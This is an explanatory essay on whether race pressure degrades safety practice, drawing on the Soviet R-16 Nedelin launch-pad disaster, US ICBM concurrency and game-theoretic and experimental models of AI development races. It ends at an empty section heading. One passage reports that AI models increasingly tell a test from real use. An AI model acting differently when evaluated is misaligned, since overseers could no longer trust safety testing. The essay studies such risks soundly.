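# Does race pressure degrade safety practice inside high-stakes technology programs?

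## What would show that a race degraded safety practice?

In a technology race, states or companies each try to build something new before a rival does. The atomic bomb, the long-range missile and the crewed Moon landing all came out of programs whose leaders believed, at least for a time, that they were in a race. Critics often say that hurrying made such programs less safe because engineers cut tests, managers approved designs that were not ready, and objections had no effect. People now have the same worry about artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States and China race to build AI far more capable than people, fear of a rival's lead could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners and officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology.

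The rivalries behind most of the evidence began with the atomic bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. Several writers on AI have studied this period for parallels, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, both countries developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. They then competed to build missiles that could carry these weapons between continents, and in 1960 a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad. Both countries entered the race to the Moon with rockets from their missile programs. A fire during a ground test killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, and American astronauts won the race in 1969. In AI, the direct rivals are mostly companies, each trying to have the leading frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time), while politicians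 in Washington speak of a race with China.

### Race pressure and schedule pressure

Race pressure is pressure to go faster because people believe a rival may get there first. Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a deadline, whether it was set because of a rival, an anniversary, a budget, a customer or anything else. Race pressure often leads to schedule pressure, because a manager who fears a rival will usually set a deadline, but many deadlines have other causes.

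A hypothetical rocket team plans to launch in October. Its director hears that another country has moved a similar rocket to the pad, and responds to this race pressure by cutting a six-week vibration test so the team can launch in August. The team could also face schedule pressure without a race. If there were no other country but the team's funding lapsed at the end of September, the director might cut the same test to launch while there was still money to pay the launch crew. The rocket would be equally untested in both cases, and the engineers may feel the same strain, but the remedies differ. An agreement with the other country might have saved the test in the first case, but it would not have solved the funding problem in the second.

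Race pressure comes from what people believe about a rival's progress, and they can be wrong. In the late 1950s leading US experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a crash program to catch up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites a 1961 US intelligence estimate that put the Soviet force at four such missiles, against about forty American ones. In the Second World War, fear of a German bomb moved most of the scientists who called for the American bomb project, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. Americans in both programs still worked under race pressure. It also helps to know whether managers thought they were ahead or behind. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants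 who lagged their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### Testing, design review and dissent

Safety practice is what a program does to find and remove hazards. Three parts of it leave enough written records to check: testing, design review and the handling of dissent.

A loss of testing is the easiest sign to see, because programs write their test plans in advance. The plan may list a thirty-day run when the log shows nine days, or include a test that nobody ran. Engineers may also test an earlier version than the one that will fly, or lower the pass mark after seeing the result. Some programs practice concurrency, which means building and fielding a system while still designing and testing it, so all the tests may take place but too late to protect the first users. A dropped test is not always a loss, however. NASA (2020) expects its projects to ask for relief from requirements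 that do not suit them. Under its governance handbook, whoever set the requirement must approve the request, unless they have delegated that power. Managers one level up must hear of it in time and can overrule the decision, which goes into the project's records. A test dropped through this process for a technical reason differs from one that a manager cuts because the deadline is close.

A design review is a formal check, by people with power to withhold approval, that a system is fit for the next step. Approval with items still open can be a sign of lost safety practice, but NASA's rules allow it under certain conditions. Under *NPR 7123.1D*, its rules for systems engineering, a review is complete once the parties agree on how to deal with every discrepancy and request for action, the open items are closed or have an adequate and timely plan for closure, and the responsible official has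 signed a memo. Even at the flight readiness review, which decides whether a vehicle may launch, waivers (written permissions to miss a requirement) can remain in force if the reviewers have examined them and accept the remaining risk. An open item becomes a loss of safety practice when nobody examined it, when the plan to close it lapses, or when the reviewers could not really have said no. NASA tries to protect their ability to say no by funding its technical authorities, the officials who oversee engineering and safety, separately from the programs they oversee.

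Dissent handling covers who hears a safety objection, who must answer it, and what happens to the person who raised it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges mishaps in which people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard. Under the agency's formal procedure, the two sides establish which facts they agree on, then jointly present their positions to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency, and an official who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must give the dissenter an explanation. Some other US agencies offer much less. *Stifling Dissent*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a disagreement from channels that must investigate it and reach a conclusion. It reports few public cases in which either kind led to a change.

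It is a loss of safety practice when managers leave an objection unanswered, or when they answer it but also transfer the objector to another job. If managers heard the objection and gave reasons for overruling it, that is not a loss, even if the objector later turns out to have been right.

### How an AI model gets from data to release

An AI developer first collects and cleans huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data, a process that runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In post-training, staff train the model on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalize bad ones, testing it along the way until it meets their specifications. Before release, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or behavior, such as breaking into other people's computers.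 Somebody must then decide whether the results are good enough. Many developers have a safety framework for this, a set of written rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though risk management in the industry remains largely voluntary. Once the developer approves the model, engineers build it into a product with filters and other tools, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface, or download the model itself. The developer monitors how people use it and issues updates. A company can also have its own staff use a model before any public release, or without one, which is called internal deployment.

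The stages of rocket engineering map only roughly onto AI development. Pre-deployment evaluation corresponds to testing, and approval under a safety framework most closely resembles a design review, although a company can rewrite its own framework. The stages also overlap and repeat, so there may be no single moment like a launch. A full set of evaluations gives less assurance than a full set of engine tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risk it will pose in use, and reports that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use. A developer that halves its evaluations has plainly changed a safety step, but the added risk is harder to estimate. It depends partly on the other safeguards in place, since developers layer them across training, deployment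 and monitoring to limit the damage when one fails (second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

### Five questions for every case

To blame a race for a loss of safety practice, an investigator has to answer five questions about the program:

1. Did its managers believe they had a rival who might get there first?
2. Did that belief set the date?
3. Did a safety step change, whether a test, a review or the handling of an objection?
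4. Did the change contribute to harm, or to added risk?
5. Is there a comparable program without the pressure, and did it keep the step?

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, come close to answering all five, though in a field without the risk of catastrophic accidents. They studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific promise from what a researcher could have known before starting, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the object of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and those structures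 were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a sizable gap.

Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on, but controlling for complexity barely changed Hill and Stein's result. They also looked at researchers who were not racing, in structural genomics groups, which are federally funded teams whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, against more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as one would expect if competition was lowering quality. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers perceived. Those who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

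This is about as good as evidence on racing gets, but it does not carry over directly to missiles or spacecraft. Hill and Stein could compare many small, similar projects, while a historian of the Moon race has only two large and very different ones. The damage in their study was also largely reversible, since later teams recovered most of the lost quality for roughly $120,000 for a typical structure.

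Deadlines seem able to do harm even without a rival, so the reason for a program's deadline needs to be checked separately. In 1992 Congress passed a law that set deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, after two decades without any. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that the deadlines harmed the final stages of review, when officials settle a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. The FDA had disputed an earlier, similar study. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among such drugs, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked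 their statistics and stood by them. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the fact that a program had a rival and dropped a test is weak evidence that the race degraded safety, unless someone also shows that competition with the rival determined the deadline.

Managers' statements about whether a race degraded safety practice are weak evidence. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, who chaired the board investigating the space shuttle Columbia's 2003 breakup, said every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers lower down had all reported a lot of it. Calendars, budget requests and memos from before the accident are better evidence.

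Harm here includes added risk, because luck can hide unsafe practice. On the shuttle Discovery's 2005 flight, a three-foot slab of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and narrowly missed doing serious damage. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reports that two independent review teams found schedule pressure had played a role in deciding how many safety modifications to attempt before the flight. The crew returned safely, but the shortcut had still put them at risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organizations learn little from such events because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterward. Repeated often enough, this becomes normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

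### Where the record misleads

Accidents lead to inquiries and long reports, while safe successes mostly don't, so the published record contains far more about programs that failed. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how selecting cases by their outcome can distort a conclusion. She took three well-regarded studies in comparative politics whose cases all shared the outcome under study, and retested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed every time. Suppose that ten rockets blew up and all ten had flown with an open waiver. If the ninety rockets that flew safely also had open waivers, the explosions are no evidence that the waivers were a bad idea, though they may have been.

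Hindsight is a further problem because people who know an outcome tend to think that it was likely all along and that they expected it. They also tend to settle on one cause and neglect the others. After an accident, investigators who look for a skipped test will probably find one, and it will seem decisive. It is fairer to ask what the people who skipped it knew at the time. The best evidence is documents written before the accident, such as review minutes, test logs and the original text of any objection.

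Secret programs may have left such records that outsiders cannot read. The US government kept its information on the true size of the Soviet missile force secret for years, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, so some of the Americans in the race could not check whether the Soviet force was large enough to justify it. Secrecy also worsens the bias toward accidents, because an explosion is harder to hide than a canceled test. Trade secrecy creates a similar problem at AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, evaluate and safeguard most leading models, and least about those kept inside the company. The lack of a public record of skipped evaluations is therefore only weak evidence that a company ran all its evaluations.

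## Why would a race make careful people accept more risk?

Even careful managers who judge the danger correctly may cut a test they believe in if they expect a rival to win otherwise and think the rival's victory would be bad enough. Researchers have modeled this reasoning mathematically, mostly for AI. A model can't prove that the people who built missiles or Moon rockets thought this way, but it can help identify what to check in the records, such as how close the rival seemed and how much the managers minded losing.

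### How a small lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, because its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

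A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how bad it is to lose. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the second team might then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake, the second team needs a safety level slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. It would win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The two options are equally good when

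s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team would overtake at just under 0.3, because it could then expect almost 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

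| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

This leaves both teams worse off. In the example with a 60% chance of disaster, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But if the leader alone raises its safety level, it loses the race to a team whose safety level is even lower than the leader's original one.

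Under the same formula, a team that underestimates its lead can choose less safety than it otherwise would. A team with a true lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 could choose complete safety, but if it wrongly thought its lead was 0.1, it would choose a safety level of 0.2. The American experts who overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s made this kind of error, though evidence of whether it reduced safety would have to come from historical records.

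### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues show this most simply for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If capabilities vary over the same range as safety levels, and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. A team's precautions make a difference only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, so the team loses less by cutting them.

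As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead, but teams that don't know where they stand have neither reason.

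These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that each team chooses its safety level only once and that every precaution slows it down. Real programs can change their safety level when they see what a rival is doing, and a test sometimes saves time by catching a fault before it destroys a prototype.

### When rivals can slow down together

More recent models cover companies that compete over months or years. Gan (2026) models three AI developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. They compete during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a large commercial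 prize. The racing labs finish in 18 months. If a common rule instead sets the same share of computing power for every lab, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, that computing power doubles every six months, and that labs discount the future by 0.25% a month. Gan then set how strongly an early finish affects the prize so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these choices. It also involves something close to a pause, with the labs spending only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research.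 If the rule could delay them by a year at most, they would finish in 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The gap arises because a racing lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest, and because it fears losing the prize. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces risk 33 times as much as the common rule would require. This ratio is also sensitive to the inputs, and drops to about seven if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

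One cautious lab makes little difference in Gan's model. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. For this reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

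The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She and her co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. They argue that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

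Under some conditions, firms could slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. The firms face a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's does.

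Racing here means moving at speed 1, and pacing means keeping the technology level with safety knowledge. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever technology is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This is the extra profit growth they get when both race instead of pacing, and it outweighs the risk even for the two of them together.
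- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the firms can settle into pacing but not into an endless race. This is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races, and the risk is now large enough that slowing down for a while pays even then.
- Between the thresholds, either outcome can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still keep racing because neither can achieve that outcome alone. Faster safety progress helps by lowering both thresholds.

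Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months and g is 0.5, it can race unnoticed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. For intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor openness about unreleased models. They assume these models are harmless until deployment, which may understate the danger when a company already uses them internally.

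Armstrong and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion about openness because the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. The missile and Moon races lasted for years, so the assumption that rivals can respond fits them better. But Fudenberg and Koh's model also requires each side to see the other's progress accurately, which the Americans did not do in the missile race.

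### How people behave when they compete

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired strangers online to play companies competing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split them if tied.

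A player who won or tied could also lose all earnings from the game to a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each from a game of average length, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

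The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Part of that difference could come from differences between the participants, since 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

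Fernández Domingos and Han also ran exploratory analyses that they had not preregistered. In the clearest pattern they found, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the models in which one side's haste leads the other to hurry, but the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

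The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move. Without that adjustment it was not significant (p = 0.113), and in a simpler analysis the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

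Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show that racing itself makes people take more risks. Showing that would require a comparison group that faced the same choice without an opponent. The lack of one is a serious problem because Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some players may have chosen it just for the money.

In Hill and Stein's study of protein structures, the more important structures tended to be of lower quality. Hill and Stein measured importance by the number of citations they predicted for each structure. The link was weaker among a comparison group of federally funded teams, which had less reason to race. Hill and Stein explain the result with a model in which scientists decide how long to let a project mature. Waiting improves the work but increases the chance that someone else publishes first. Important questions attract more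 competitors, so scientists rush the most important projects.

Only about 11% of the most promising structures were in a race, compared with about 7% of the least promising. Actual races were therefore too rare to explain much of the drop in quality. If competition caused the drop, most of its effect must have come from the fear of rivals who might not exist. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry even though they can't see how far their competitors have got. Hiding competitors' progress therefore doesn't remove race pressure, even if it would help in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

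### When safety pays

The main objection is that an unsafe product can also lose a race. A company whose product fails may lose its customers, and a rocket that explodes can delay a program longer than the test that would have prevented the explosion. Where that is true, race pressure gives managers a reason to keep the test.

How well customers enforce this depends on what they can see. The Protein Data Bank scores the quality of every structure, yet scientists still rushed. Hill and Stein cite earlier work finding that structures in top general-interest journals tended to be lower in quality than those in less prominent specialist journals, so the most prestigious customers, in this case journals, were not the most demanding about quality. People who fly in a spacecraft or rely on an AI system have more to lose than a journal editor. But they can only punish problems that they notice and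 can trace to the company, and a higher risk of a rare accident is hard to notice before one happens.

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it does to others, could work even when customers don't notice a problem. As a rough estimate of its potential, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 33% if each lab had to count all of the risk that its own research adds but still competed for the prize. Under a common rule, it would be 6%. It is hard to see how a court could collect damages after a catastrophe that had destroyed the company and its insurers, so liability is probably more useful against smaller accidents.

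The remaining reason for restraint is fear of the disaster itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fear does not slow a race at all, because all the racers would suffer the same catastrophe. The loss, however large, therefore cancels out of each racer's decision about when to deploy.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about two states that could build AI far more capable than people. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a state which pauses takes full precautions, so a pause can prevent the disaster. If losing control of the technology would be harmful enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, both states would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. If the states are nearly level and fear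 a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is currently limited but growing as more people take the danger seriously.

The disagreement is largely about whether one side's restraint would make a disaster less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the answer can depend on the size of the lead. Enmity is the loss a team suffers if a rival wins, divided by the loss it suffers in a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at −1 instead of 0. The loss from a rival's win is still 0.5, but the loss from a disaster rises from 1 to 2, so enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the teams are exactly level, however, the safety level is zero no matter how bad the disaster would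 be.

Fear also affects only managers who believe the danger is real. Managers who have stopped seeing the danger through normalization of deviance may take the same risks as managers who see it but would rather gamble than lose, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

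## How did the missile race change testing and launch safety?

On 24 October 1960, a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan now called Baikonur, with about 250 people around it. The R-16 was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States, and it had never flown. The Soviet Union's existing ICBM, the R-7, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to a history by a Baikonur veteran at the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. The R-16's designer, Mikhail Yangel, chose propellants that do not need to be kept cold, so crews could launch it much sooner. These propellants are poisonous and corrosive, and they ignite on contact with each other.

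### From fueling to explosion

Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to fly the first R-16 before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes the launch as a present for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Nedelin also chaired the State Commission, the senior officials who oversaw the tests and set the launch date, so the person with the most power to stop the launch was also one of its strongest supporters.

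Yangel sent the missile to the range in September with many technical problems unsolved. Crews moved it to the pad on 21 October and fueled it on 23 October. Safety rules required nonessential staff to leave before fueling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. The range commander, Major General Konstantin Gerchik, did not feel able to enforce the rules on Nedelin, his superior. When the crew found propellant leaking at more than 140 drops a minute, managers judged the leak acceptable and assigned a chemical team to contain it.

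Once the missile was fueled, the crew had no procedure for draining it, and the propellants were so corrosive that a drained missile could not have been used for another launch attempt. That evening, technicians sent a command to break the membranes that kept propellant away from the second-stage engine. Because of a faulty control panel, the command broke membranes in the first stage instead. A few minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off without a command, and a device that distributed electric current failed. With the membranes broken, the missile could stay fueled for only two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb, or one day, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

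The safe choice was to cancel the launch, drain the missile and send it back to the factory. Preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, so the team would have missed the anniversary. Gerchik later said that his staff had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but that their superiors refused. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a forum post by Lorenzo von Matterhorn that retells the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, attributes the proposal to a single lieutenant colonel whom nobody supported. The post is a weak source for such details, but in both versions somebody proposed the safe course and the people in charge rejected it. Crews repaired the missile on the pad while it was still fueled.

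On 24 October the launch team ran several tests and launch preparations at the same time. After another delay, Nedelin drove to the pad and sat down 15 to 20 meters from the missile, and other officials followed. Eyewitnesses reported that the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice that day to ask when the R-16 would fly. Two colleagues, apparently hoping to talk Yangel into another postponement, took him away from the pad for a cigarette break, which probably saved his life.

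The explosion began with a switch that activated the missile's systems in sequence during flight. After earlier tests, someone had left it in its post-launch position, and the crew had to return it to zero. As they did, the switch passed through the setting that opened a valve to start the second-stage engine. The valve had power because the crew had already connected the onboard batteries. They had also broken the second-stage membranes, which left the valve as the last barrier between the propellants and the engine. At 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, the engine started and burned through the fuel tank of the stage below.

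According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the State Commission decided that afternoon to reset the switch half an hour before launch, without considering that the batteries would be live by then. If so, a group of senior officials formally approved the fatal reset, which accounts of the accident often treat as one person's slip.

Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not mention the other victims. A secret official list from that week named 74 dead and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb counts 92 dead by adding 16 of the injured who later died and two more bodies that searchers found. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's *В Байконуре прошли традиционные мероприятия, посвященные памяти ракетчиков* (2019) gives an official figure of 78 but also cites Chertok's 126. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150. The figure of 92 is the easiest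 to check because it starts from a list of names.

A government commission under Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, found that earlier tests had missed a design flaw in the control system that allowed the engine valve to open during launch preparations. It also concluded that the crew could have prevented the fire by resetting the switch before turning on the power, and that the managers had been too confident in the missile to analyze their decisions properly. The commission punished nobody and recommended more tests of the control system and better safety measures, but it wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing to resume in November.

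### A rival or an anniversary?

The Soviet Union was racing the United States. Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) calls the R-16 an answer to the American Atlas missile, and NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* attributes Nedelin's haste to pressure to show that the country had working ICBMs. The Soviet Union had very few, although Khrushchev had boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

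The race does not explain the launch date, however. Air & Space reports Chertok's account that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule and that its first launch was due in July 1961, until Nedelin moved it forward to beat the anniversary. On that schedule, the missile exploded about nine months before it was supposed to fly, and the team could have taken a month or two to prepare another one and still been well ahead of the original plan. Chertok was not a neutral witness, because he worked for Sergei Korolev, Yangel's main competitor among Soviet designers, but RussianSpaceWeb also gives the anniversary as the goal.

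Some of the race pressure may have come from inside the Soviet Union. Korolev was developing another ICBM, the R-9, and Lorenzo von Matterhorn says that the people behind the R-16 wanted to outdo him. If so, an agreement with Washington would not have removed that pressure.

The R-16's first flight, on 2 February 1961, is the best available comparison, because it came about three months after the explosion, when the rivalry with the United States was as strong as before. According to the Russian Emergencies Ministry, no more than 20 people were near the missile this time, and Yangel watched from a bunker, as the rules required. The range also introduced strict controls on everyone near a missile on launch day. The program could evidently compete with the Americans without crowding the pad. However, the controls did not prevent every accident, and a fire in an R-9A silo killed eight people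 exactly three years after the explosion.

The rivalry probably contributed to the disaster, because it made the R-16 important enough for the Kremlin to telephone the pad. But a month's delay seemed unacceptable because of the anniversary deadline, and nobody at the range could enforce the rules because of Nedelin's rank.

### Fielding missiles before the tests were over

According to The Space Review, the R-16 entered service in November 1961, while its flight tests officially continued until February 1962. The United States practiced this overlap, called concurrency, on a larger scale and as a deliberate policy. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ICBM program from 1954, had contractors build factories and launch sites while engineers were still designing and testing the missiles.

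Concurrency saved years. The B-52 bomber took about nine years to go from a written requirement to service. The Air Force put its first armed Atlas on alert in October 1959, about five years after Schriever's program began. The Air Force also paid for a second missile, the Titan, partly in case the Atlas didn't work.

The Air Force left itself little time to learn from failures. The first Atlas to enter service was the D model, whose first three test flights failed in the spring of 1959. It first flew successfully in July, and the Air Force declared it operational in September. The danger was that crews would have to live and work beside missiles and launch equipment with undiscovered faults. The failed flights were not in themselves a loss of safety practice, since nobody was on board and engineers learned from the wreckage.

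The Air Force started building missile silos before it had finished testing them. In December 1960 an elevator failed at a prototype silo in California while lowering a fully fueled Titan I, and the explosion destroyed the silo. Nobody died, but contractors had been building Titan I sites in Colorado since 1959, so any correction to the design meant changing sites already under construction. The Atlas F was also kept in a silo and raised to the surface by an elevator. Four of its 72 silos blew up in 1963 and 1964 while crews were practicing loading propellant. More testing might have prevented some of these explosions, although handling liquid oxygen in a deep concrete shaft would have been dangerous on any schedule. By the end of 1965 the Air Force had retired every Atlas and Titan I, so some of the silos it had hurried to build were in use for only about three years.

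The Minuteman suited concurrency better because it burned solid fuel, so crews never had to load propellant in the silo. Its first flight, in February 1961, used all three live stages, an approach called all-up testing that managers of the Moon program later adopted. Construction of the first Minuteman base, in Montana, began the following month.

The first ten Minuteman missiles at the base went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, before the base was finished. The missile's designers had required two separate control centers to agree to a launch, so that one crew could not fire the missiles alone. Only one center was ready, so the Air Force improvised a way to operate without the other. The Air Force plainly skipped this safety step because of the Soviet Union, but it did so out of fear that war was about to start rather than fear that a rival would build something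 first.

### The Searcy fire

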